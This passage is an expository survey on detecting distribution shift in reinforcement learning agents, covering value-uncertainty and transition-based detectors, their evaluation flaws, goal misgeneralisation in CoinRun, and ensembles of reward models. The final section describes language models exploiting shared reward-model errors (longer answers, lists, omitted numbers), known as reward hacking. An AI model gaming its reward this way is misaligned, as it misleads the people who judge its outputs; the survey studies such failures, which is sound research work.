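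Supervised learning has a similar problem. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports Li and colleagues' argument that Bayesian and ensemble methods estimate uncertainty about an input's label, not about whether the input comes from another distribution. For example, a classifier can be justifiably confident about the label of an unusual photograph.

Conversely, a state can be familiar while its value is uncertain. Zanger and colleagues trained 128 value networks on a chain of states and evaluated policies that sometimes took an action missing from the data. The data covered every state, but uncertainty was highest near the start of the chain, where the agent still had many chances to take that action.

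Such states can also raise the threshold, so that new states go undetected. In the corridor with the untried exit, under the policy "always go forward", the values of stepping forward from s₁ and s₂ have variances of 0.164 and 0.2025. A threshold set from these two steps would be about 0.20. A completely new state whose value has a standard deviation of 0.4 would have a variance of 0.16, so it would not set off the alarm.

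Changes in dynamics are even harder to detect, because Q(s,a) doesn't take the next state as an input. Suppose the agent has learned the corridor perfectly, including an exit reward of 1. Someone then alters the corridor so that stepping forward from s₂ leads back to s₁. The agent now walks between s₁ and s₂ forever and earns nothing. Every value network still predicts 0.81 at s₁ and 0.9 at s₂, as would the exact posterior given the training data. Both states are familiar, so no score that depends only on the current state and action can reveal the change. A detector that compared each next state with the expected one would detect the change the first time the agent stepped forward from s₂.

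Detectors that measure how far a state is from the training data have the same weakness. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* notes that one standard distance measure is insensitive to abnormalities that don't change the overall distribution of states. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a separate term for changed transitions to its measure of policy uncertainty.

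The CartPole results are compatible with this limitation. A longer pole moves differently, so the cart and pole soon reach unusual combinations of position and speed, where the value networks can disagree. This disagreement triggers the alarm only after the change has affected the motion, which may be too late for a car that is already sliding.

A change in reward may not alter what the agent observes. If the corridor's exit reward changes from 1 to −1, the correct value of stepping forward from s₁ changes from 0.81 to −0.81. The agent's observations stay the same, so its value estimates and their uncertainty do too. Charpentier and colleagues did not test changes in reward because such changes would not affect the trained model.

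### When the estimate itself fails

Other misses come from the network, for example through feature collapse. Suppose a robot's value depends on its distance from a goal, and after training the network's only feature is that distance. Three heads multiply it by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. At a distance of 3, they predict 5.7, 6.0 and 6.3, which gives a variance of 0.06. If a person now steps in front of the robot for the first time, the feature stays at 3 and the variance at 0.06. If hitting a person could carry a penalty, a correct posterior would be much wider, so the low variance is an estimation failure.

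Prior functions can help if they process the original observation through their own layers. When the person appears, the priors' outputs change but those of the trained heads don't, so the two no longer cancel and the predictions spread out. This may be one reason priors improved detection in the mirrored grid, although that experiment didn't test the explanation.

Results on Pong also suggest that a more abnormal image doesn't always produce more disagreement. When Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro increased the Gaussian noise, the ensemble's best AUROC rose from 0.647 to 0.831. But it fell from 0.910 to 0.841 when they increased the motion blur, and from 0.823 to 0.634 when they made the pixels coarser. Strong blurring may remove the details that made the networks disagree. These scores are the best of several trials, however, so some of the decline could be chance.

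Dropout's failure in the mirrored grid is also an estimation problem, as is the collapse of an ensemble's spread away from its data. The mirrored grid tests value uncertainty fairly well, because the training data don't determine the values when the goal is on the other side. Changing the actions is a poor test, since even the exact posterior would show no extra uncertainty until the agent reached an unusual state.

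If states are labelled only by the environment they came from, AUROC can't distinguish a poor uncertainty estimate from an accurate one that doesn't reveal the change. To separate these failures, researchers could use a task small enough to compute the exact posterior and compare it with the network's estimate in each state. If the two agree and the uncertainty still doesn't reveal the change, a larger ensemble or a better prior won't help.

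## Do detectors that watch transitions do better?

A detector that compares each next state with the expected one can catch changes that don't affect the value estimates, such as the step from s₂ back to s₁ in the altered corridor. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used a recurrent network to predict future states from past ones and treated large errors as a warning. They also adapted common reinforcement learning environments into benchmarks for detecting changed dynamics.

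### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They call a situation out-of-distribution when the environment's dynamics have changed severely, and treat sensor noise as a separate problem.

The trained policy first runs in its ordinary environment. Five networks then train on resampled versions of the recorded transitions. Given a state and action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every variable of the next state. Learned models tend to become less accurate when they predict many steps ahead, but this detector predicts only one.

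At each step, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network and compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows. For n state variables, the error of one draw ŝ is

d = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − s′ᵢ)²

In the version Mittag and colleagues tested, the anomaly score is the smallest of these errors. Suppose the networks predict that a car will stop at 10 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If it stops at 11 metres, one of the draws will almost certainly be very close to that, so the score is near 0. If it stops at 20 metres, the closest draw is at about 13.2 metres and the score is about 46. The score therefore allows for ordinary randomness, which a plain prediction error would not.

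### Patterns over several steps

Some faults don't make any single step surprising. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which distorts a whole series of readings in the same way. To imitate this, they trained agents with random sensor noise and then changed only how the noise at one step depended on earlier noise:

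Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

With φ = 0 the noise is independent from step to step, and with φ = 0.95 it changes slowly.

Suppose the true state is constant and the noise always has a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on independent noise predicts the average reading, so its squared error averages 1, and this average stays the same when the noise becomes correlated. In a test of this kind, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51.

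Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings of each state variable, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. It passes these to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random values and gives high scores to points it isolates in few splits. DEXTER then averages the scores over the state variables. Its AUROC on the same test was 0.89.

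A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up small deviations over time. If Aₜ is the anomaly score and Ā its average on normal data, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

If a fault raises the average score by 0.1, the running total grows by about 0.1 per step and passes a threshold of 2 after about 20 steps, even if no single score is unusual. DEXTER+C took 20 steps on average to detect the correlated noise. PEDM with the same rule raised no alarm before the episodes ended at 200 steps.

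Hundreds of statistics may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but used only two features, the mean of the window and a measure of how similar its last reading is to the earlier ones:

similarity = c · exp(−D/σ²)

Here D is the sum of squared differences between the last reading and each earlier one, and c and σ are adjustable constants. DEEDEE scored higher than DEXTER on 16 of 24 tests with correlated noise and tied on one. It trained in about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and four minutes for PEDM.

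Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why two features that don't explicitly involve time can detect correlated noise. A calculation for the constant state suggests that they can because correlation changes the distribution of both features. With ten readings and independent noise of variance 1, D averages 18. With φ = 0.95 and the same variance, it averages about 4, because neighboring readings are alike. The standard deviation of the window's mean also rises from 0.32 to 0.92, because the errors cancel much less.

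The results differ for faults that Haider and colleagues designed, such as an offset added to every action or a change in body mass. Nasvytis and colleagues tested minor and severe versions of five of these faults in two environments. DEXTER had the higher AUROC on nine of the ten minor faults, and PEDM on nine of the ten severe ones. But Haider and colleagues had found that the minor faults changed the agent's average reward by 1% or less, and they argue that a detector shouldn't be expected to raise an alarm for such faults. By that standard, DEXTER's better scores on minor faults would mean more unnecessary alarms.

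### Can detection be guaranteed?

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) proposed COTD, a detector they claim has a guarantee. It uses five conditional variational autoencoders, which compress the next state into a simpler code and then reconstruct it, given the current state. A transition that was rare in training tends to produce a large reconstruction error.

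The threshold comes from conformal prediction. Prashant and colleagues collect reconstruction errors from further runs in the training environment and set the threshold so that a fraction δ of them fall below it. COTD raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition exceed the threshold. They state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

That guarantee requires assuming that abnormal transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, because the calibration data contain only normal transitions. From these data, conformal prediction can determine only how often new normal errors will exceed the threshold, provided that they are exchangeable with the calibration errors. A fault that made the robot move less could violate the assumption by making its next state easier to reconstruct.

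Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak. With one network and δ = 0.05, 95% of both abnormal and normal errors exceed the threshold. An alarm that went off at random on 95% of steps would meet the same guarantee. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms but can lower the detection rate to as little as 75%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-positive rate. A designer could instead set the threshold above 95% of the normal errors, which would limit false alarms to about 5% per network without guaranteeing any detection rate.

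### A direct comparison with value uncertainty

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the paper's experiments are still informative. They also offer a rare comparison between detectors that watch transitions and a value-based detector, the dropout version of Sedlmeier and colleagues' method. One test measured whether each detector could recognise states that the agent had rarely visited in an unchanged environment. Another changed physical parameters such as gravity, mass or motor strength.

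| Environment | Rare states: value dropout | Rare states: COTD | Changed physics: value dropout | Changed physics: PEDM | Changed physics: COTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.632 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.853 | 0.860 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.737 |

Value uncertainty was about as good as COTD at recognising rare states, but worse at recognising changed physics. This is expected, because it depends on the current state and action but not on what happens next. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it did worse than chance because it was usually lower after the physics changed.

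The comparison is not a fair test of value uncertainty in general. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' own experiments, ensembles did much better than dropout. Prashant and colleagues also left out the value detector's results for random disturbances to the agent's actions, because that detector wasn't designed to catch them.

### Comparing scores at the same moment

Haider and colleagues started each fault at a random point in an episode, then labelled the steps before it normal and the steps after it abnormal. The DEXTER and DEEDEE experiments used the same method. A detector that responds only to the passage of time can score well under this method.

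Suppose a "detector" outputs only the number of steps since the episode began. If the fault always starts at the same step, the detector's AUROC is a perfect 1. If the fault is equally likely to start at any step and researchers pool the steps of many episodes, the AUROC is still 0.83. Real detectors can have a milder version of this flaw because prediction errors often grow late in an episode, for example when a spacecraft touches the ground.

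Matched-time evaluation removes this effect. It pairs every run that has a fault with a clean run that has the same random seed, and compares each abnormal score with the clean score at the same step. The step counter gives identical scores in both runs, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench around this comparison. One of its eight detectors uses an idea from chaos theory, measuring how quickly similar stretches of a trajectory move apart. Its AUROC was 0.90 when the benchmark compared steps before and after the fault, but 0.54 when the compared steps were matched by time. The detector also scored 0.81 on clean runs whose later steps had been falsely labelled abnormal, so most of its apparent success came from drift. PEDM's AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.87, which was the best average with matched times.

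### Which faults remain hard

The benchmark's first results come from one LunarLander policy, with 20 abnormal runs for each of nine faults. The table shows the best detector for each fault and the share of normal steps it would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
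| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density model | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Larger movements at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| Stuck engine control | Density model | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| Movements that grow gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% |
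| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a real reading from the spacecraft a few steps earlier, and successive delayed readings follow each other normally. The only clue is that they don't match the actions recorded beside them.

The labels may partly explain the low score for the last fault. The benchmark labels every step after the fault starts as abnormal, including steps when the main engine is off and the spacecraft moves normally. If the engine fired on 30% of those steps, a detector that recognised all of the firing steps and ranked the rest at random would have an AUROC of only 0.65.

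A high AUROC doesn't ensure a timely alarm either. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at its highest score on held-out normal data. PEDM then took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm after a fault began, out of 334 remaining, with runs without an alarm counted as 334. It never raised an alarm for the engine-dependent fault.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger comparison. It tests 15 detectors with matched times in six environments, including a simulated humanoid and a simplified Atari game, with ten separately trained policies in each. The researchers chose the strength of each fault before seeing any detector's results.

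The paper's own detector, ACTI, trains two small networks. One estimates the probability q_f of the next state given the current state and action, and the other works backward and estimates the probability q_r of the current state given the next state and the same action. ACTI calculates

i = log q_f(s′|s,a) − log q_r(s|s′,a)

Some normal transitions, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground, are hard to predict. If they are equally hard to predict in both directions, the subtraction cancels the difficulty and leaves only what is unusual. ACTI then measures how far i is from its normal average at that time step, in standard deviations, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

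ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. But the backward network, the paper's central idea, didn't help. A version with only the forward network had almost the same AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so the paper recommends that version.

Simpler choices explain more of the result. At medium fault strength, averaging scores over 20 steps instead of using each one alone raised AUROC by 0.040 but delayed alarms by four steps. Using a separate normal average for each time step added 0.009. Across all strengths, including the agent's actions added 0.010, although the estimated gain was 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no matched times. ACTI's lead over PEDM was 0.041, about the same as the gain from averaging over time. PEDM scored each transition separately, so it might have nearly matched ACTI with the same averaging.

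For these faults, detectors that compared a prediction with the outcome also did better than one that measured only disagreement. An ensemble's disagreement about the next state, measured before the outcome was known, had an average AUROC of 0.864, while the prediction error of a single ordinary network reached 0.911.

The study also repeated the false-label test on clean runs. Eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, gave significantly different scores to the earlier and later steps even though no fault had occurred. Without matched times, this drift would have counted as successful detection.

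The average of 0.958 covers only four of the benchmark's nine faults, because the others did not meet the study's conditions in every environment. The four are noisy sensors, readings dropping to zero, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. Delayed readings qualified only in LunarLander and the Atari game, where ACTI scored about 0.68 on them.

### How many alarms would be real?

At a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal steps, ACTI also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how common abnormal steps are. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 steps:

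| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 9,900 | 1,267 |

Only 95 of the 1,362 alarms, or 7%, would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 1%.

A designer also couldn't set this threshold in advance, because it depends on scores from abnormal steps. The study's practical threshold used only normal data and flagged 5% of normal steps. Even if it caught every abnormal step, only 17% of alarms would be real. These figures are per step, and an operator might see fewer separate alarms because averaging over 20 steps makes false alarms cluster. Still, operators may learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false.

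### What these detectors give up

PEDM, COTD and ACTI learn a model of the environment, which a model-free agent was supposed to avoid. This can require little extra computation, since ACTI's networks trained in about seven seconds and the agent never plans with them. But these detectors need enough data to predict the next state well, which is harder for camera images than for a few positions and speeds. DEXTER and DEEDEE don't learn a model, but they still don't account for the agent's goal.

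Neither study tested a value-based detector on OOD-RL-Bench. None of the 15 detectors uses rewards as input, so changing only the reward left all their scores unchanged. A separate control that did use rewards detected large changes with an AUROC of 0.96, but many agents receive no reward signal after training.

A detector could also combine the agent's own value estimates with the observed transition by computing the TD error. In the altered corridor, the step from s₂ back to s₁ gives a TD error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17, whereas training had reduced the error at s₂ to zero. The TD error requires no model of the environment and responds only to changes that affect the predicted return, but it would be noisy in a random environment. None of the detectors in these benchmarks uses it.

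The faults are artificial. Every test ran in simulation, and in OOD-RL-Bench each fault began at a fixed time. Three of the four faults in ACTI's average score were edits to recordings of normal runs, so the agent never acted on the false readings. A real sensor fault would change the agent's behavior, which might make the fault easier to detect or cause an accident before it is detected.

Transition detectors also don't measure whether a change matters. A car with worn shock absorbers may bounce differently at every bump and still arrive safely, while a slight loss of grip near a cliff may be disastrous. Yet the worn shock absorbers can produce the larger prediction error. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) found in *Can you trust your Agent?* that detectors had difficulty separating harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. They also note that an alarm improves safety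 only if a suitable fallback can take over. A car may be able to slow down, but for some systems even doing nothing is dangerous.

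## Why can an agent pursue the wrong goal without any sign of doubt?

Value uncertainty and transition detectors both respond to something unusual, either in the agent's situation or in what happens next. But an agent can also do the wrong thing in situations it handles easily. It may have learned a goal that matched the intended one throughout training, and still pursue it skilfully when the two goals require different actions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike failures caused by a badly designed reward, it can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designer wanted.

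### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, the platform game on which Sedlmeier and colleagues tested policy entropy. The agent starts at the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the level. The team trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

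When the coin was then put in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin on the way. They had learned to move right, which had always led to the coin.

The score alone may not reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin.

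The coin had no discernible effect on the agent's value estimates either. Langosco and colleagues compared the value network's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin, and found that values were much higher near the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the value network assigned its highest value to the position just before the wall. The actor was moving right while the critic assigned high value to reaching the wall, so an uncertainty estimate on the critic would have concerned a different goal from the one the agent pursued.

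Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

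The training objective also matters. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and is out of place in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.001 on average, so training for average return may never correct it. Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return, and it can be 1 in the level where the coin is out of place. Training to minimise the largest regret gives that level full weight, even though it is rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest expected regret. This approach still needs a level generator that can produce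 the rare levels, so its designer must have allowed for the coin being elsewhere.

### Why separately trained networks agree

Even when the reward could come from either the coin or the end of the level, the networks in an ensemble may not disagree about which it is. A small linear example shows why. Suppose each network predicts the reward as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The feature x₁ is 1 at the end of the level and 0 elsewhere. The feature x₂ is 0.1 when the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise. Its value is small because the coin fills few pixels.

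In training, the two features always occur together, with a reward of 1. The data therefore require only that w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1. Weights of 1 and 0 reward the end of the level, weights of 0 and 10 reward the coin, and both fit perfectly. But gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature. Starting near zero, it arrives at about w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0.10 in every network. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, an ensemble predicts the following:

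| Situation | True reward | Mean prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of level, with coin | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| End of level, no coin | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Coin in the middle | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The networks' predictions are wrong by 0.99 in both new situations but differ from each other by at most about 0.01. A posterior that assigned equal probability to "the coin gives the reward" and "the end gives the reward" would have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both.

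The usual remedies don't help here. Resampling can't separate the two features, because they occur together in every training level. Adding networks only gives a more precise estimate of the same small spread. Increasing the standard deviation of the starting weights to 5 would raise the spread for the misplaced coin to 0.5, but a harmless novelty with a feature of size 1, such as a new wall color, would then have a spread of 5, so an alarm would still rank the coin well below the wall.

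Disagreement can greatly understate ignorance because it measures only the variety among the solutions that training finds, and the data may allow many others. In the changed corridor, even an exact posterior given the training data could not have revealed the change. The misplaced coin is a different problem because the coin is visible, so a posterior that gave substantial weight to both goals would be uncertain when the coin is moved.

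Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, that use features the network is biased toward, or that provide more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the training data made color more important than shape. They report that the behavior in each experiment was consistent across training runs with different random seeds, as we would expect if a shared bias determines the goal. They did not measure disagreement between value networks, so this consistency supports the explanation but does not test it directly.

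### Ignorance when every state is visible

The agent in CoinRun can see everything it needs to, including the coin, but it doesn't know how what it sees relates to the reward. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that this kind of ignorance makes a fully visible environment partly hidden.

Let D be the agent's experience in a finite set of training levels. Many environments M are compatible with D, and they differ in how untried levels work. If the agent's prior is right, the expected return of policy π after training is

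J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is the return in environment M and the average is over the posterior. This is the same as playing a game in which someone secretly draws M from the posterior at the start of each episode. The agent sees the state but not which M it is in. A problem with hidden information of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, so Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP.

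One example is a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right one. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos correctly, so training favors the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

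In a second example, an agent guesses what an image shows until it is right, and each wrong guess gives a reward of −1. Suppose that, given the evidence, a new image has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a coat, and γ = 0.9. In any single environment, the best policy always gives the same answer to the same image. An agent that always answers "shirt" is wrong forever 40% of the time, which gives a return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so its average return is −4. An agent that switches to "coat" after a wrong guess averages −0.4. An agent without memory can do fairly well by guessing at random, and averages −0.89 if it picks each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right.

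Ghosh and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on a task like this with images of clothing. On unfamiliar images, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same mistake. Its results improved when it switched to random guesses after the first error, and also when it tried the labels in order of estimated value. The right amount of randomness depends on what the agent doesn't know about each image. An ordinary entropy bonus doesn't adjust for that, and they proved that it can therefore perform arbitrarily badly.

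In CoinRun, an agent that thought the reward was equally likely to come from touching the coin or from reaching the end of the level could simply touch the coin first, then continue to the end if the level didn't finish. This would get the reward in either case, whereas running straight to the end might miss it half the time.

In practice, it is hard to get a posterior that includes both possibilities. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on resampled sets of levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of them favors. With 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of three games and matched it on a fourth. A plain ensemble of policies also beat PPO in a maze game, but by less than LEEP did. With only 50 maze levels, PPO did worse on new levels than its untrained starting policy, while LEEP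 did not. These gains were on new levels of the same kind as the training levels. Resampling CoinRun's levels would again put every coin at the far right, so it would do nothing to make any of LEEP's policies learn the other goal.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that recognised its doubt could ask someone for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the mentor, with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the mentor chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help.

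Five of the signals came from the agent's action probabilities, including entropy and the probability of the most likely action. The agent did better with any of the five than with no help. But it mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin.

The team then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to one point and flags inputs that land far from it. Deep SVDD did better than the action signals when it used the agent's internal features, but barely better when it used the raw images. Asking at random times, with no measure of uncertainty, significantly beat the action signals and about matched Deep SVDD.

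Timing probably explains this. If a level takes 100 steps and the coin lies halfway, an agent that asks for advice at random on 10% of steps gets it about five times before reaching the coin. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no advice until it has run past the coin.

To measure what was possible, Trinh and colleagues also trained two policies directly on the test levels to learn when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The policy given the raw images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. The team concludes that the agent's features don't represent the coin. This fits the value network's lack of response to the coin, though directly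 testing whether the coin's position can be recovered from the features would give stronger evidence. If the features don't represent the coin, no uncertainty estimate computed from them can respond to it.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison. It introduced YRC-Bench, in which an agent decides at every step whether to act or to hand control to an expert for a penalty. The comparison covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and a robot arm. No method was the best in more than three environments, and handing over control at random with a well-chosen probability was among the strong methods. Methods based on action scores beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

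The agents had no access to the expert or the test conditions while learning when to ask. To choose a threshold, Danesh and colleagues deliberately undertrained a copy of the agent and had the fully trained agent act as the expert. In most environments, this worked nearly as well as choosing thresholds with knowledge of the real test conditions. But replacing the threshold rule with a neural network trained under those conditions brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments, so the main weakness seems to be the rule of asking whenever a single score is high. In 15 environments, these networks did better when their inputs included the raw observations than when they used only the agent's internal signals.

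Neither study tested disagreement among value networks. In *Some Supervision Required*, Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022) used a critic's uncertainty to decide when an agent should follow an expert, and found that this could speed up learning. The agent imitates the expert's action when that action's upper confidence bound is sufficiently higher than that of the agent's own action. But it does this only during training, when rewards can still correct it. With every training coin at the far right, the expert would run right too, and the critic would learn nothing about coins elsewhere.

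### Forcing networks to disagree

If training keeps finding the same solution, researchers can penalise the networks for agreeing. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis, 2022) does this for classifiers by training several output heads to fit the labelled data but predict differently on unlabelled data from the new conditions. A person then labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the most accurate head.

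Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with a related method, D-BAT. For two possible labels, 0 and 1, D-BAT adds this loss on each unlabelled example:

−log[ P₁(0)P₂(1) + P₁(1)P₂(0) ]

Here P₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. If both networks give the same label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 3.9. If they give 0.99 to opposite labels, the loss is 0.02. DivDis instead penalises statistical dependence between its heads, so one head's answer should not help predict the other's.

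The right choice between D-BAT and DivDis depends on the unlabelled data. Suppose one network has learned to recognise the end of the level, and a second should learn to recognise the coin. If every unlabelled image shows exactly one of the two, the correct second network disagrees with the first on every image, which suits D-BAT. If the coin is equally likely to be present wherever the agent is, the networks should agree on half the images, which suits DivDis. On image classification tasks, Benoit and colleagues found that each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data departed from the method's best case. Using the second-best network design and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two networks did not meaningfully help.

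This makes the resulting disagreement hard to interpret as a measure of ignorance. It proves that the labelled data are consistent with more than one answer, but its size depends on the penalty as well as the data, and the networks can satisfy the penalty by disagreeing about something irrelevant.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where Armstrong works. After training on the ordinary levels, ACE collected images from the first 50 steps of 50 levels with misplaced coins, without seeing any rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The agent could maximise the average of the two, or show a person an example of each and ask which was right.

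| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The agent with the chosen goal sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so it had evidently learned to seek coins, but it still missed more than a quarter of them. The comparison also favors ACE, because its final agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with misplaced coins and the ordinary agent did not. The method also needs images of the new conditions before the agent has to act in them, and a designer cannot supply these for an unforeseen change.

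### Reward models that share a mistake

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human preferences. They train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different errors.

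In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more on the highest-scoring responses, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

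Each ensemble combined five reward models. To summarise Reddit posts, the team sampled several summaries and kept the one with the highest score. That summary beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model also preferred the ensembles' summaries.

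All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with reinforcement learning, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which left less to get wrong. Subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from the score made little difference overall, and it can't penalise a habit that all the models score highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the responses so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

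*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) formalizes this. If a language model is trained optimally on the average score of n reward models, drawn independently from the same training process, its true reward approaches that of a model trained on the mean of all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore removes the errors if that mean is correct, but it can't remove errors the models share. For example, suppose every reward model overrates lists by 1 point on average, with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Averaging 25 of them reduces the random error to 0.2 but leaves the shared error at 1.

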